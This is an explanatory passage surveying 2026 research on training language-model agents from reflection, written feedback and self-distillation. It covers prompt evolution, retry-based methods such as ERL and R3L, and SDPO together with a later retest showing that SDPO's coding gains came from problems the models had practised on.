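| What the model saw when rewriting | Mean gain, five datasets | Without LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| A balanced mix of failures and successes | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| A random mix | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| No examples, but new prompts tested on three | 4.5 | 2.5 |
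| No examples and no such test | 1.4 | 0.0 |

Using failures alone gave the largest average gain, almost entirely because it raised the LiveBench-Math score from 34.0% to 67.7%. Part of that increase may have come from the prompt getting the model to finish sooner rather than improving its maths, because an answer that hits the length limit counts as a failure.

The most surprising result is in the fourth row, where a model that saw only the task description and the current prompt, and had its suggestions tested, did slightly better than one that studied a random mix of real attempts. Much of the apparent learning from reflection may therefore come from trying several prompts and keeping the one that scores best, just as part of Reflexion's gain came from retrying. Testing the new prompts also worked better than having a model judge them, by 1.5 points on average.

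No strategy won on every dataset. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, none of the rewritten prompts beat the starting prompt. Success on the examples used to choose the prompts also didn't always carry over to new examples. On IFBench, the strategies gained 10.7 points on the examples used for choosing but only 2.9 on new ones.

These differences are rough because Zhou and Cheng ran each combination once, with one model. When they repeatedly evaluated an unchanged prompt on HotpotQA, its score varied by more than a point. The results are good evidence that no single recipe is always best, but they don't reliably rank strategies that are a point or two apart.

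### Training a model to write better lessons

In all these methods, the model that writes the lessons is not specifically trained to write them. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) adds this training, using two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. One copy, the actor, does the tasks and is not trained. The other, the reflector, is trained to read records of three or five attempts and write new instructions for the actor.

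The reflector was trained with GRPO, and its reward was how often the actor succeeded when repeating the same few tasks with the new instructions. The reflector was still asked to write for future tasks, because otherwise it could earn its reward by noting details of the repeated tasks, such as where a mug was.

The test was stricter than the training because the actor met new tasks in every round, had one try at each, and faced only task types that the reflector had never trained on. In the simulated house, for instance, the reflector trained on tasks such as cleaning or heating an object and putting it somewhere, while the tests involved cooling an object or finding two of them.

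| Household tasks, three records per reflection | Initial instructions | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and place it | 13.3% | 42.4% | 49.2% |
| Find two objects and place them | 27.7% | 34.6% | 42.5% |

The trained reflector also scored higher than the untrained one on four unseen types of task in MiniHack, a simple grid-based game, with one exception. On the hardest type, which involves zapping a wand, it scored 14.1% against the untrained reflector's 18.8% when both read three records, but it scored higher when both read five.

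On the cooling task, most of the gain over the initial instructions came from reflection itself, and training added less. The gains over the initial instructions are somewhat inflated because each reflector's score is that of its best prompt out of ten, measured on the same tasks used to choose that prompt. This affects both reflectors, so the comparison between them is fairer.

Shalev and colleagues then tested the reflectors trained on MiniHack in the simulated house. The one that read five records beat the untrained model on four of six types of task and nearly doubled the success rate on heating an object, from 21.9% to 40.6%. The one that read three records did worse than the untrained model on all six. The ability to draw lessons can apparently carry over to a quite different setting, but not reliably.

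Sparse rewards can still be a problem when training the reflector, because GRPO has nothing to learn from if none of the candidate instructions leads to a success. With three tasks per batch, each training step also replays 384 episodes, which is practical for a short game but not for a month-long project. The approach would help with long projects only if a reflector trained on many short tasks could write good lessons about long ones, which this experiment didn't test.

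### Evolving prompts while training the weights

*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) introduces E-SPL, a method that updates both a model's system prompt and its weights. For each problem, the model makes five attempts under each of three prompts. E-SPL updates the weights much as GRPO does, comparing each attempt only with the other four under the same prompt. It then uses the same attempts to improve the prompts. A fixed copy of the original model takes the best-performing prompt, compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem, and proposes at most two edits per problem. It then merges the proposals into one revision.

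Because the weights keep changing, prompt scores from different rounds aren't comparable. E-SPL therefore compares prompts within each round and rates them with TrueSkill, a system similar to chess ratings.

| Test | Prompts only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.3% | 56.3% | 60.6% |
| HMMT 2025 (competition maths) | 48.6% | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| BeyondAIME (harder maths than in training) | 40.0% | 38.8% | 45.1% |
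| Answering questions with a search tool | 34.0% | 44.2% | 48.6% |

The maths results come from DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, and the search results from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They help answer one of the questions GEPA left open. In maths, changing only the prompts of these much larger models worked about as well as changing only their weights, but it was clearly worse for using a search tool. GEPA's lead over GRPO on HotpotQA therefore doesn't hold for search tasks in general.

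Combining prompt evolution with weight training, as E-SPL does, scored highest on all four tests. Raising the attempts per problem in weights-only GRPO training from five to E-SPL's fifteen increased its scores only to 50.5% on HMMT and 39.2% on BeyondAIME, so the difference in attempts could explain at most part of the gap. Evolving the prompts first and training the weights afterwards reached 58.1% on AIME, better than either alone but below the combined method. The reflections added about 20% to the running time. Most of these figures come from single runs on small tests, though three runs on BeyondAIME gave nearly the same result each time.

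### What written lessons can't hold

A prompt has limited room, so E-SPL keeps each principle to about 32 words and merges those that overlap, and memory systems for long series of tasks have to select which lessons to keep and retrieve. The records are even longer than the lessons. Three coding episodes of 131,000 tokens each come to nearly 400,000 tokens for one reflection, while the models in the GEPA experiments could process about 16,000 at a time. In Shalev and colleagues' experiments, the untrained reflector usually did worse with five records than with three.

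Lessons can also conflict, since a rule that fixes one task may hurt another. In Zhou and Cheng's experiments on GPQA, the prompt written from failures alone corrected 26% of the wrong answers but made 20% of the right ones wrong. The score fell because most answers had already been right. When Agrawal and colleagues merged prompts from different branches of GEPA's search, it helped GPT-4.1 mini on average but cut Qwen3-8B's score on IFBench from 38.6 to 28.2.

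Some lessons are wrong. One of E-SPL's principles gives a formula for the largest number that always divides certain products. For the product of four consecutive whole numbers, it gives 12 instead of 24. Zhang, Chen and Stadie found that such rules can still help. Anyone who reads the prompt can correct them, while a similar error in the model's weights would be much harder to find.

Finally, some skills are hard to put into words. The time zone of the shop's records fits in one sentence, but the ability to write sound import code quickly does not. Zhang, Chen and Stadie describe this as a gap between two models. One has new weights $\theta'$ and the old prompt, and the other has the old weights $\theta$ and the best new prompt that anyone can find. Even then, they argue, some difference remains:

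$$\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid \theta, s_{\text{new}}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \theta', s_{\text{old}})\big) > 0.$$

This overstates skill, because the divergence also counts differences in wording that don't affect the result. Weight training's ten-point lead on the search task is better evidence that practice taught the model something the evolved prompts didn't capture. But a better search for prompts might have narrowed that lead, and Zhang, Chen and Stadie say it is hard to predict whether prompts or weights will help more in a new field.

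## Training on a second attempt made after feedback

Written feedback or a reflection can also change a model's weights if the model uses it to try a task again and then trains on that attempt. After failing the task, the model reads feedback or writes a reflection on what went wrong, then makes a second attempt. If that attempt succeeds, training makes it more likely when the model is given only the original task.

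Suppose sixteen attempts at the shop's migration all assume UTC. They all get the same score, so GRPO changes nothing. But the shop's accountant reads one of the failed reports and comments that January's total seems to include sales from the early hours of February. The agent reflects that this looks like a time-zone error, opens a receipt on its second attempt, and passes. Training can now make the agent more likely to produce everything in that attempt, including the receipt check, when it is given the task without the accountant's comment.

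If the agent passes 1% of the time without help, sixteen attempts have a 15% chance of including a success. If the comment raises its pass rate to 30%, eight first attempts followed by eight retries have at least a 94% chance. A successful retry also gives the agent a correct answer to learn from. By Patel's formula, that answer provides 6.64 bits at the unaided pass rate of 1%, compared with an average of 0.08 bits for an unaided attempt.

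What the agent learns depends on how its second attempt succeeds. If it opens a receipt, it practises a habit that would help with other shops. But if it converts from New York time only because its reflection told it to, then once the reflection is removed, it is learning to assume New York time without evidence, which works for this shop but fails for one in Chicago.

### Experiential Reinforcement Learning

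Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, built this pattern into a training method, ERL, which handles each task as follows:

1. The model makes a first attempt. The environment returns a score and some text, for example that the agent fell into a hole. Reinforcement learning updates the model on this attempt as usual.
2. If the attempt earned less than full marks, the model reads its record, the text, the score and a store of reflections that helped earlier, and writes a new reflection.
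3. The model tries again with the task and the reflection in its context.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both the reflection and the second attempt. The reflection's reward is the second attempt's score.
5. If the second attempt earned any reward, supervised training teaches the model to write it from the task alone.

The last step minimizes

$$-\mathbb{1}[r_2 > 0]\,\log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x),$$

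where $x$ is the task, $y_2$ the second attempt and $r_2$ its score. The reflection doesn't appear in the formula, so the model has to learn to do without it.

In early experiments, the model also reflected on successful attempts. Training became unstable, and the model sometimes wrote shortcuts that solved only the current puzzle.

Two of the three tests were grid games. In FrozenLake the agent must reach a goal without stepping into a hole, and in Sokoban it must push a box onto a target. Both allow at most eight moves and give a score of 1 or 0 at the end. The model received no rules, and the grids used arbitrary letters, so it had to work out what each letter meant. The third test was HotpotQA with a search tool, where partly correct answers earn partial credit. The baseline was GRPO with ten attempts per task. ERL made about half as many first attempts, plus retries, so that both methods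 used roughly the same amount of computing.

| Task and model | GRPO | ERL | ERL without written reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 6 | 87 | 59 |
| Sokoban, Olmo-3-7B | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 86 | 94 | 60 |
| FrozenLake, Olmo-3-7B | 39 | 66 | 54 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 45 | 56 | 48 |
| HotpotQA, Olmo-3-7B | 47 | 50 | 46 |

The paper's summary puts the largest improvements at 81% for the multi-step games and 11% for using tools. These are percentage-point gains in scores out of 100, which rose from 6 to 87 on Sokoban and from 45 to 56 on HotpotQA.

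In the version without written reflections, the model still made a second attempt, with the full record of the first one and a general instruction to do better. Removing the reflections lowered the score in all six settings. But Qwen still reached 59 on Sokoban, so about two thirds of its 81-point gain came from retrying with the record and training on the result. On FrozenLake, this version scored much lower than GRPO when the model was Qwen, but higher when it was Olmo. Removing the store of old reflections usually made little difference, and it raised Olmo's Sokoban score from 20 to 24. Taiwei Shi and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's early mistakes can stay in the store and mislead it later.

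These games suit reflection unusually well. The hidden rules are the same in all 10,000 training puzzles and the 100 test puzzles, so a short lesson such as "B is a box, and I can push it but not pull it" helps in all of them. HotpotQA has no such hidden rules, and the gains there were smaller.

### Restarting at the mistake

ERL's second attempt starts from the beginning, which wastes work if the early steps were sound. R3L, from a different group (Weijie Shi and colleagues), restarts at the turn identified as the mistake in the model's reflection. Its standard set-up allows eight attempts per task, four from scratch and up to four retries. For training, R3L joins the original steps before the restart to the new steps after it and leaves out the reflection.

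The original attempt and its retry are identical up to the restart, so nothing before that point can explain why one scored higher. R3L therefore gives the shared steps neither credit nor blame. If the shop's agent correctly restarts at step three, R3L doesn't penalize the first two steps. But it still penalizes the failed attempt's import code, which was sound but came after step three. R3L also multiplies the advantages of better-than-average attempts by three, because on hard tasks the many failures can otherwise outweigh the few successes.

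Retries beat first attempts at very different rates, depending on the task. Averaged over training, these were the shares that scored higher than the attempt they started from:

| Tasks | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 64.7% | 73.9% |
| WebShop | 23.7% | 36.5% |
| Competition maths | 16.4% | 27.1% |
| Simulated science experiments | 13.5% | 19.6% |

In most runs, retries initially had almost no advantage over first attempts, because the model had to learn how to write a useful diagnosis. On the household tasks, their average reward eventually rose to about 60% above that of first attempts for the smaller model and 80% above for the larger one.

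The larger model also got better at finding its mistakes in household tasks. Its restart point was within one step of the right one in 57% of cases after 100 training steps and in 76% after 400. By then, retries succeeded 85% of the time from the right place and 43% of the time from a wrong one. Weijie Shi and colleagues conclude that locating the mistake accurately causes the retry to succeed, but simple mistakes are probably easier both to find and to fix.

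With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, R3L completed 92.8% of the household tasks and GRPO 72.0%. Reflecting and retrying may account for anything from 3 to 12 of those 21 points, because two closely related versions without them scored quite differently. R3L without reflections and retries scored 89.4%, while ordinary GRPO with only the threefold weighting added scored 80.7%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only 1.5 points on these tasks, from 93.3% to 94.8%, but it gained 8.6 points on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems.

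### Learning from somebody else's comments

The accountant's comment came from outside the model. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, studied this case by having a 235-billion-parameter model comment on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. They wanted better first answers, since most users won't supply a critique. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both the first answer and the one after feedback usually didn't improve the first. The model learned to use comments well, but its first answers were about as good as if it had trained without any.

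One of their two methods trains the model to give its second answer straight away. How to score that answer turns out to be important. Suppose four first answers all fail and, after comments, all four second answers pass. If training compares the second answers with one another, as GRPO would, every advantage is zero and the comments have taught the model nothing. Song and colleagues compare each second answer with the average score of the first answers instead:

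$$A_i = r_{2,i} - \text{mean}(r_{1,1}, \ldots, r_{1,G}).$$

In the example, each second answer now has an advantage of 1. The training signal weakens only as the first answers improve, when it is no longer needed.

The model writes its second answer after reading the comment, but training changes how it answers without the comment. The standard correction multiplies each update by the answer's probability without the comment divided by its probability with it. This ratio is a product over all the tokens, so if each of 100 tokens is just 5% less likely without the comment, the ratio is about 0.6%. The correction made the updates so erratic that training went better without it, even though leaving it out makes the updates slightly biased.

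The other method trains the model to predict the comment itself. Given the task $x$ and the model's answer $y$, it adds the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y),$$

where $c$ is the comment. Every token of the comment then provides a signal, even if both answers were wrong. This is an important difference from the methods that learn from a better second attempt. If the shop's agent fails again after reading the accountant's comment, ERL has no success to imitate, but an agent trained to predict the comment still learns what an accountant would notice.

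| First-answer accuracy | Before training | GRPO | GRPO over both answers | Training on second answers | Predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

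Both methods did far better than GRPO on the puzzles and slightly better in maths. The maths rows come from one of two training sets, and the other gave similar results. Binary Matrix was an exception for ordinary training over both answers, which reached 95% there. When Song and colleagues replaced the comments with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, training on second answers worked less well, so the content of the comments mattered, not just the extra try.

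The comments came from a model with almost thirty times as many weights as the learner, and the GRPO runs did not use that model. Some of the gain therefore comes from the stronger model's knowledge. A laboratory training its best model would need people, tools or the model itself to write the comments.

### Reflection without a retry of one's own

*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reflection to set rewards and record lessons, rather than to retry the failed attempt. The model estimates what share of the subtasks it completed, and earns extra reward if that share exceeds the best success rate that earlier groups of attempts have reached on the same task. Four failed attempts can then earn different rewards, which GRPO can compare. The model also writes a lesson, and half of its later attempts can draw on such lessons.

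With Qwen2.5-7B, RetroAgent succeeded on 95.6% of household tasks, compared with 77.3% for GRPO, and its success rate on two-box Sokoban was 38.3%, compared with 11.2%. The agent could still consult its stored lessons during the tests, so not all of the improvement comes from changes to its weights. The extra reward also depends on the model's estimate of its progress, and the shop's agent would probably have judged its migration nearly complete.

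GRPO's 77.3% is well below the 93.3% it reached in the R3L experiments with the same model and the same set of household tasks. The size of a new method's lead evidently depends a great deal on how well the baseline was run.

*ReflectRL* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reflect on another model's failure. The model reads a wrong solution by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, looks for the error and solves the problem. The share of attempts with this help falls to zero during training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.4% over six maths tests with ReflectRL, compared with 37.0% with GRPO. Reading its own failed solutions helped the model only a little, and reading a weaker model's failures made it do worse. In ERL and R3L, models do learn from their own failures, but the environment adds information, such as a message about a hole. In ReflectRL the only extra information is the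 wrong solution, so its quality matters more.

### The price of a lesson

Retrying from the beginning doubles the length of an episode. For the shop, one lesson would take two hours for the failed attempt, a few minutes for the reflection and another two hours for the retry. Restarting partway saves some of that time. On household tasks with the smaller model, R3L used 75 turns per task and GRPO used 114, partly because R3L doesn't retry after a success. In each training step, R3L took 372 seconds to produce the attempts, compared with 406 for GRPO, but 104 seconds to update the weights, compared with 88. Some of the saving comes from dropping GRPO's KL penalty, which is unrelated to reflection.

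With the total held at eight attempts, R3L's score on the household tasks fell from 92.8% with one retry to 91.3% with two in a row and 89.6% with four. Each additional retry leaves room for fewer different starting attempts.

Reflection also needs its own training. *Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026) found that agents often misjudge their own outputs, including correct ones, even after seeing concrete feedback, and that standard reinforcement learning barely helps. It adds a small bonus whenever the agent's verdict on its work matches the actual result. RetroAgent includes a similar reward, which raised the household score from 91.7% to 95.6%. R3L keeps training the model on reflections that led to better retries, and Weijie Shi and colleagues report that the ability to reflect deteriorates in methods that don't. A reward for the right verdict is easy to compute because the score already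 shows whether the attempt succeeded, but it doesn't check whether the agent found the cause, so an agent that correctly judges that its migration failed can still wrongly blame the import code.

All the retry methods also need an environment that can run again. A text game restarts instantly. R3L needs to restore the exact state before the mistake. The shop could do this by saving a copy of its database at each step, but many real projects make changes that nobody can undo.

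## Using feedback to grade every token: self-distillation

A model can also learn from feedback without repeating the task. Suppose the shop's accountant comments on the failed migration, as before. The model rereads the record of its attempt with the comment in its context, and computes how likely it would have been to write each token if it had known what the accountant noticed. That probability should fall sharply at step three, where the agent assumed UTC, but hardly change in the import code. Training can then discourage the assumption and leave the import code alone. This doesn't require restoring the shop's database or spending two hours on a second attempt.

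In self-distillation, a model learns to imitate its own predictions made with extra information. The copy that sees the extra information is the self-teacher, and the copy that doesn't is the student. In January 2026, Hübotter and colleagues introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a general training method based on this idea, which they later presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

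### How SDPO assigns credit

For each task, SDPO goes through these steps:

1. The student writes a group of answers, as in GRPO. The environment returns a score for each, and often some text, such as an error message.
2. For each answer, the training program writes a longer prompt. It contains the task, the error message and, if another answer in the group passed, that successful answer.
3. The model computes its next-token probabilities at every position of the original answer, once after the plain task and once after the longer prompt.
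4. Training moves the plain probabilities towards the informed ones.

The self-teacher only scores existing text, which is much faster than generating new text, so step 3 adds little to the time needed to produce a long answer.

The loss adds up the KL divergence between student and self-teacher at each position,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big),$$

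where $x$ is the task, $y$ the student's answer and $f$ the feedback. Each update treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed, so the student moves towards the self-teacher and not the other way round.

Reducing this loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a separate advantage for every possible token $v$ at every position $t$:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

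The advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. GRPO instead uses one number $A_i$ for all of attempt $i$.

*Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, 2026) illustrates this with a small programming task. A user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so this list includes n. The user replies that the list shouldn't include n. The corrected code uses `range(1, n)`, which has a closing bracket where the model wrote a plus sign.

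The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic. The GRPO column assumes that one of the other three answers in a group of four passed.

| Token | Student | Self-teacher | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.25 |
| `range` | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.25 |
| `+` after n | 0.95 | 0.05 | −2.94 | −0.25 |
| `)` after n (not written) | 0.04 | 0.93 | +3.15 | none |

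GRPO discourages every token in the answer equally, whereas SDPO discourages only the plus sign and encourages the closing bracket, which the model never wrote.

(The update weights each advantage by the probability that the student already gives the token. If the student thought the closing bracket almost impossible, the bracket would get hardly any direct push, even with a huge advantage. To save memory, SDPO also computes advantages only for the student's 20 or 100 likeliest tokens at each position, depending on the experiment, and treats the rest as one.)

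An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets about 21,000 separate advantages, compared with one in GRPO, but not 21,000 times as much information. The advantages all come from the feedback, the answer and what the model already knew, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information about the task than those do. If the accountant's comment is wrong, SDPO will spread the error over thousands of tokens.

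The student also learns to act on the feedback without seeing it. In the programming example, it becomes more likely to leave out n whenever a user asks for the numbers from 1 to n, even if that user wants n included.

Because the self-teacher uses the same weights as the student, it changes during training, and the two can drift together. With no safeguard against this, the best accuracy in the coding experiments was 36.1%, and training eventually broke down. Freezing the self-teacher at its starting weights gave 48.8%, and moving its weights 1% of the way toward the student's at each update gave 49.3%.

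### Results on code and science questions

The main test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems released between February and May 2025. When a program fails, the environment reports either the type of error and the line, or the input, the program's output and the expected output. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% after 80 training steps with SDPO, and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

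Hübotter and colleagues also tried training on successful second attempts, as in the previous section. That reached only 42.7%, even though it needed twice as many generated answers per step. Grading the student's own answers seems to have worked better here than giving it improved answers to copy.

SDPO can also run without rich feedback, using only the successful answers in a group to grade the failed ones. The only outside information is then the pass-or-fail scores, as in GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions and on choosing the right calls to software tools. The table gives the best accuracy within five hours of training, with the settings tuned separately for each case.

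| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 67.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 74.5% | 80.6% | 63.3% | 71.4% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.3% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Tool use | 68.1% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.5% |

SDPO did clearly better than GRPO in chemistry and physics, worse in biology, and about as well elsewhere. In chemistry, Olmo3-7B scored higher after one hour of SDPO training (68.0%) than after five hours of GRPO.

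SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's, averaging 256 tokens against 821 for Qwen3-8B. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, used the word "Wait" 25 times and chose the wrong option, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. But shorter answers aren't always better. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues trace some losses in maths performance to the disappearance of such hesitation.

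SDPO's advantage over GRPO depended on model size. Among the Qwen3 models, it was slight at 0.6 billion weights and large at 8 billion. In the older Qwen2.5 family, SDPO beat GRPO at 7 billion weights but did worse at 1.5 billion. Hübotter and colleagues attribute this to how well the self-teacher can use feedback. A model that can't work out from an error message which part of its program was wrong will grade the tokens badly, and the student will learn from those grades.

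Averaging the two methods' advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, helped the smallest model but slightly lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B.

### Richer feedback or finer credit

SDPO uses more information than GRPO and also assigns it to individual tokens. To separate the effects of these two differences, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in an answer got the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version still used the error messages, and it beat GRPO. Performance improved further when the student's most likely token at each position got its own advantage, and it was best when each of the 100 most likely tokens did.

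So richer feedback was useful even without finer-grained credit. This may be partly because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails, while the averaged version still learns from it.

They also varied what the self-teacher saw, training each version for 60 steps:

| Extra information for the self-teacher | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error output only | 39.9% |
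| A successful answer from the same group | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed answer | 44.5% |

Error output alone didn't reach the 41.2% that GRPO achieved in 80 steps, though its shorter training may explain the gap. The large gain came from combining error output with successful answers. An error message helps with problems the model has never solved, and a successful answer shows one way to fix the error.

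Adding the failed answer to the self-teacher's prompt made things worse. The self-teacher has to score that answer anyway, and also including it in the prompt biased the self-teacher towards what the student had written.

### Learning before the first success

If no attempt at a task succeeds, GRPO never changes the weights, whereas SDPO can change them after the first failure. For example, a program might crash because it tries to read an eleventh item from a list of ten. The feedback identifies the line, and the update makes that mistake less likely. The next programs might run but return the wrong number, which produces different feedback and another update. The model can move towards a solution this way before any attempt succeeds.

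Hübotter and colleagues tested this on 19 hard LiveCodeBench problems, training a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each one until it found a solution. Before this training, the model had less than a 50% chance of solving each problem at least once in 64 attempts. For nine problems, which they called very hard, that chance was below 3%. They kept only problems that at least one of the methods solved.

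One alternative was to keep sampling from the untrained model. The other was to keep the model fixed and add the feedback from earlier attempts to its context, which holds about 32,000 tokens and was full after roughly 800 to 1,000 attempts. From then on, each new piece of feedback replaced an old one.

| Chance of a solution within 2,750 attempts | Repeated sampling | Feedback in context | SDPO |
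|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 hard problems | 72.3% | 68.4% | 78% |
| The 9 very hard problems | 41.5% | 35.6% | 53.2% |

SDPO solved every problem that the other two methods solved, plus one that neither did. In its fastest run on that problem, it found a solution on attempt 321, after 20 updates.

The self-teacher couldn't have supplied these solutions directly. When the untrained model read feedback on one failed attempt and tried again, it never succeeded on 15 of the 19 problems. It could apparently recognise that parts of a program were wrong without being able to write a correct one, and repeated updates based on those judgments led to a solution. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a model can learn from failures alone, which isn't possible with outcome-only training.

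According to the paper's summary, SDPO reaches the same chance of success with a third of the attempts, but that ratio applies to the very hard problems at the point where the chance reaches 22%. The saving was smaller in the average number of attempts before the first solution, which was 1,739 for SDPO and 2,180 for repeated sampling, counting each unsuccessful run as 2,750 attempts. SDPO needed fewer attempts on ten of the 19 problems and more on seven. Its biggest gains were on two problems that it solved in fewer than 30 attempts on average, where sampling took more than 300.

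A few hundred attempts take little time on a programming problem that can be checked in seconds, but 321 attempts at the shop's migration, at two hours each, would take 642 hours.

### The October 2026 retest

In October 2026, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, pointed out that the main coding experiment had trained and tested on the same problems. Each LiveCodeBench problem comes with a set of unit tests, which run the program on different inputs. Hübotter and colleagues had trained on all 131 problems with half of each problem's tests, then evaluated on the same problems with all the tests. The 48.8% therefore measures how well the model solved problems that it had already practised. (The original paper also noted that this beat Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5% on the public leaderboard, which isn't a fair comparison if only one of the models practised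 on the test.)

Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems in half, training on one half and testing on the other. They trained for 200 steps instead of 80, repeated every run four times, and otherwise followed the original settings. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost.

| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, practised problems | SDPO, practised problems with new unit tests |
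|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +23.1 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +22.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 | +18.3 | +16.7 |

SDPO didn't improve any of the three models on new problems, and it made Olmo-3-7B much worse. On practised problems, most of the gain remained when the unit tests were new, so the models had learned to solve those problems rather than just memorising the answers to particular tests.

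The extra training doesn't fully explain this. After 80 steps, the length of the original experiment, Qwen3-8B scored 30.1% on new problems with SDPO and 33.3% with GRPO, compared with 30.6% before training. On practised problems at that point, SDPO was ahead with all three models. With Qwen3-8B, for example, it scored 48.6% and GRPO scored 43.8%. The retest therefore reproduced the original result and showed that it had measured performance on practised problems.

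Even on problems the models had practised, GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps with both Qwen3 models, though Olmo-3-7B continued to do better with SDPO. The models trained with SDPO also wrote fewer distinct solutions to each problem, which fits the idea that they had settled on particular answers.

With GRPO, Qwen3-8B gained about 25 points on the problems it trained on but only 3.7 on the held-out ones, which amounts to two or three of about 65 problems. The training set is just as small, and over 200 steps each problem came up about a hundred times, with eight attempts each time. Any method might overfit under those conditions. SDPO might do better with thousands of different problems, but GRPO improved somewhat on new problems with the same small training set.

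### New questions in the same field, and in others

The retest results were more mixed in science and tool use. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in one field at a time and tested it on held-out questions in all five fields.

| Trained on | SDPO, same field | GRPO, same field | SDPO, change in other fields | GRPO, change in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 52.5% | 51.0% | −12.8 | +1.2 |
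| Chemistry | 77.7% | 68.9% | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 73.5% | 76.2% | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 73.1% | 72.4% | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 53.5% | 66.3% | +0.9 | −2.1 |

Unlike in coding, SDPO improved the model on new questions in the same field. In chemistry, it raised accuracy from 41.3% to 77.7%, well above GRPO. Averaged over the five fields, the two methods reached nearly the same final accuracy, at 66.1% and 67.0%, though SDPO usually improved faster at first. In tool use, however, SDPO left the model slightly below its starting accuracy of 57.9%.

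The kind of answer required may be one reason for the difference. Adhinarta and colleagues note that the science questions only require choosing one of four options, whereas a contest problem takes several steps of reasoning to answer.

SDPO made the model much worse in fields other than the one it was trained on. After training on physics, for example, the model's accuracy on tool use fell from 57.9% to an average of 12.5%, though this varied a lot between runs. GRPO left accuracy in the other fields almost unchanged.

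Some of that damage may come from large updates. In these runs, SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's. Adhinarta and colleagues took SDPO's setting from the original paper and lowered GRPO's because GRPO was unstable at the higher rate. In the original coding experiment, where SDPO used the lower rate, its average score on unrelated tests fell only from 43.5 to 42.4, while GRPO's fell to 41.8. Those tests measured different abilities, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it would be worth trying SDPO in science with a lower learning rate.

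Other groups found much the same pattern before the retest. *I-SDPO* (2026) reports that plain SDPO averaged 65.7% on science questions from the same collection, compared with 56.7% for GRPO, so its advantage within a field isn't limited to the original experiments. *DemoPSD* (2026) trained models on these questions and tested them on GPQA, another set of science questions that differs in style and difficulty. With SDPO, accuracy on GPQA peaked early and then fell. In chemistry, it dropped from 40.5% to 28.6%. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that SDPO could speed up learning within a field when the self-teacher's signals were stable and suited to the task, but that it struggled outside the field.

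Long reasoning in maths seems even harder for SDPO. *STEPS* (2026) ran SDPO and a close variant on maths problems with Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode. The researchers tried more than 12 configurations and saw accuracy on validation problems fall as the answers got shorter.

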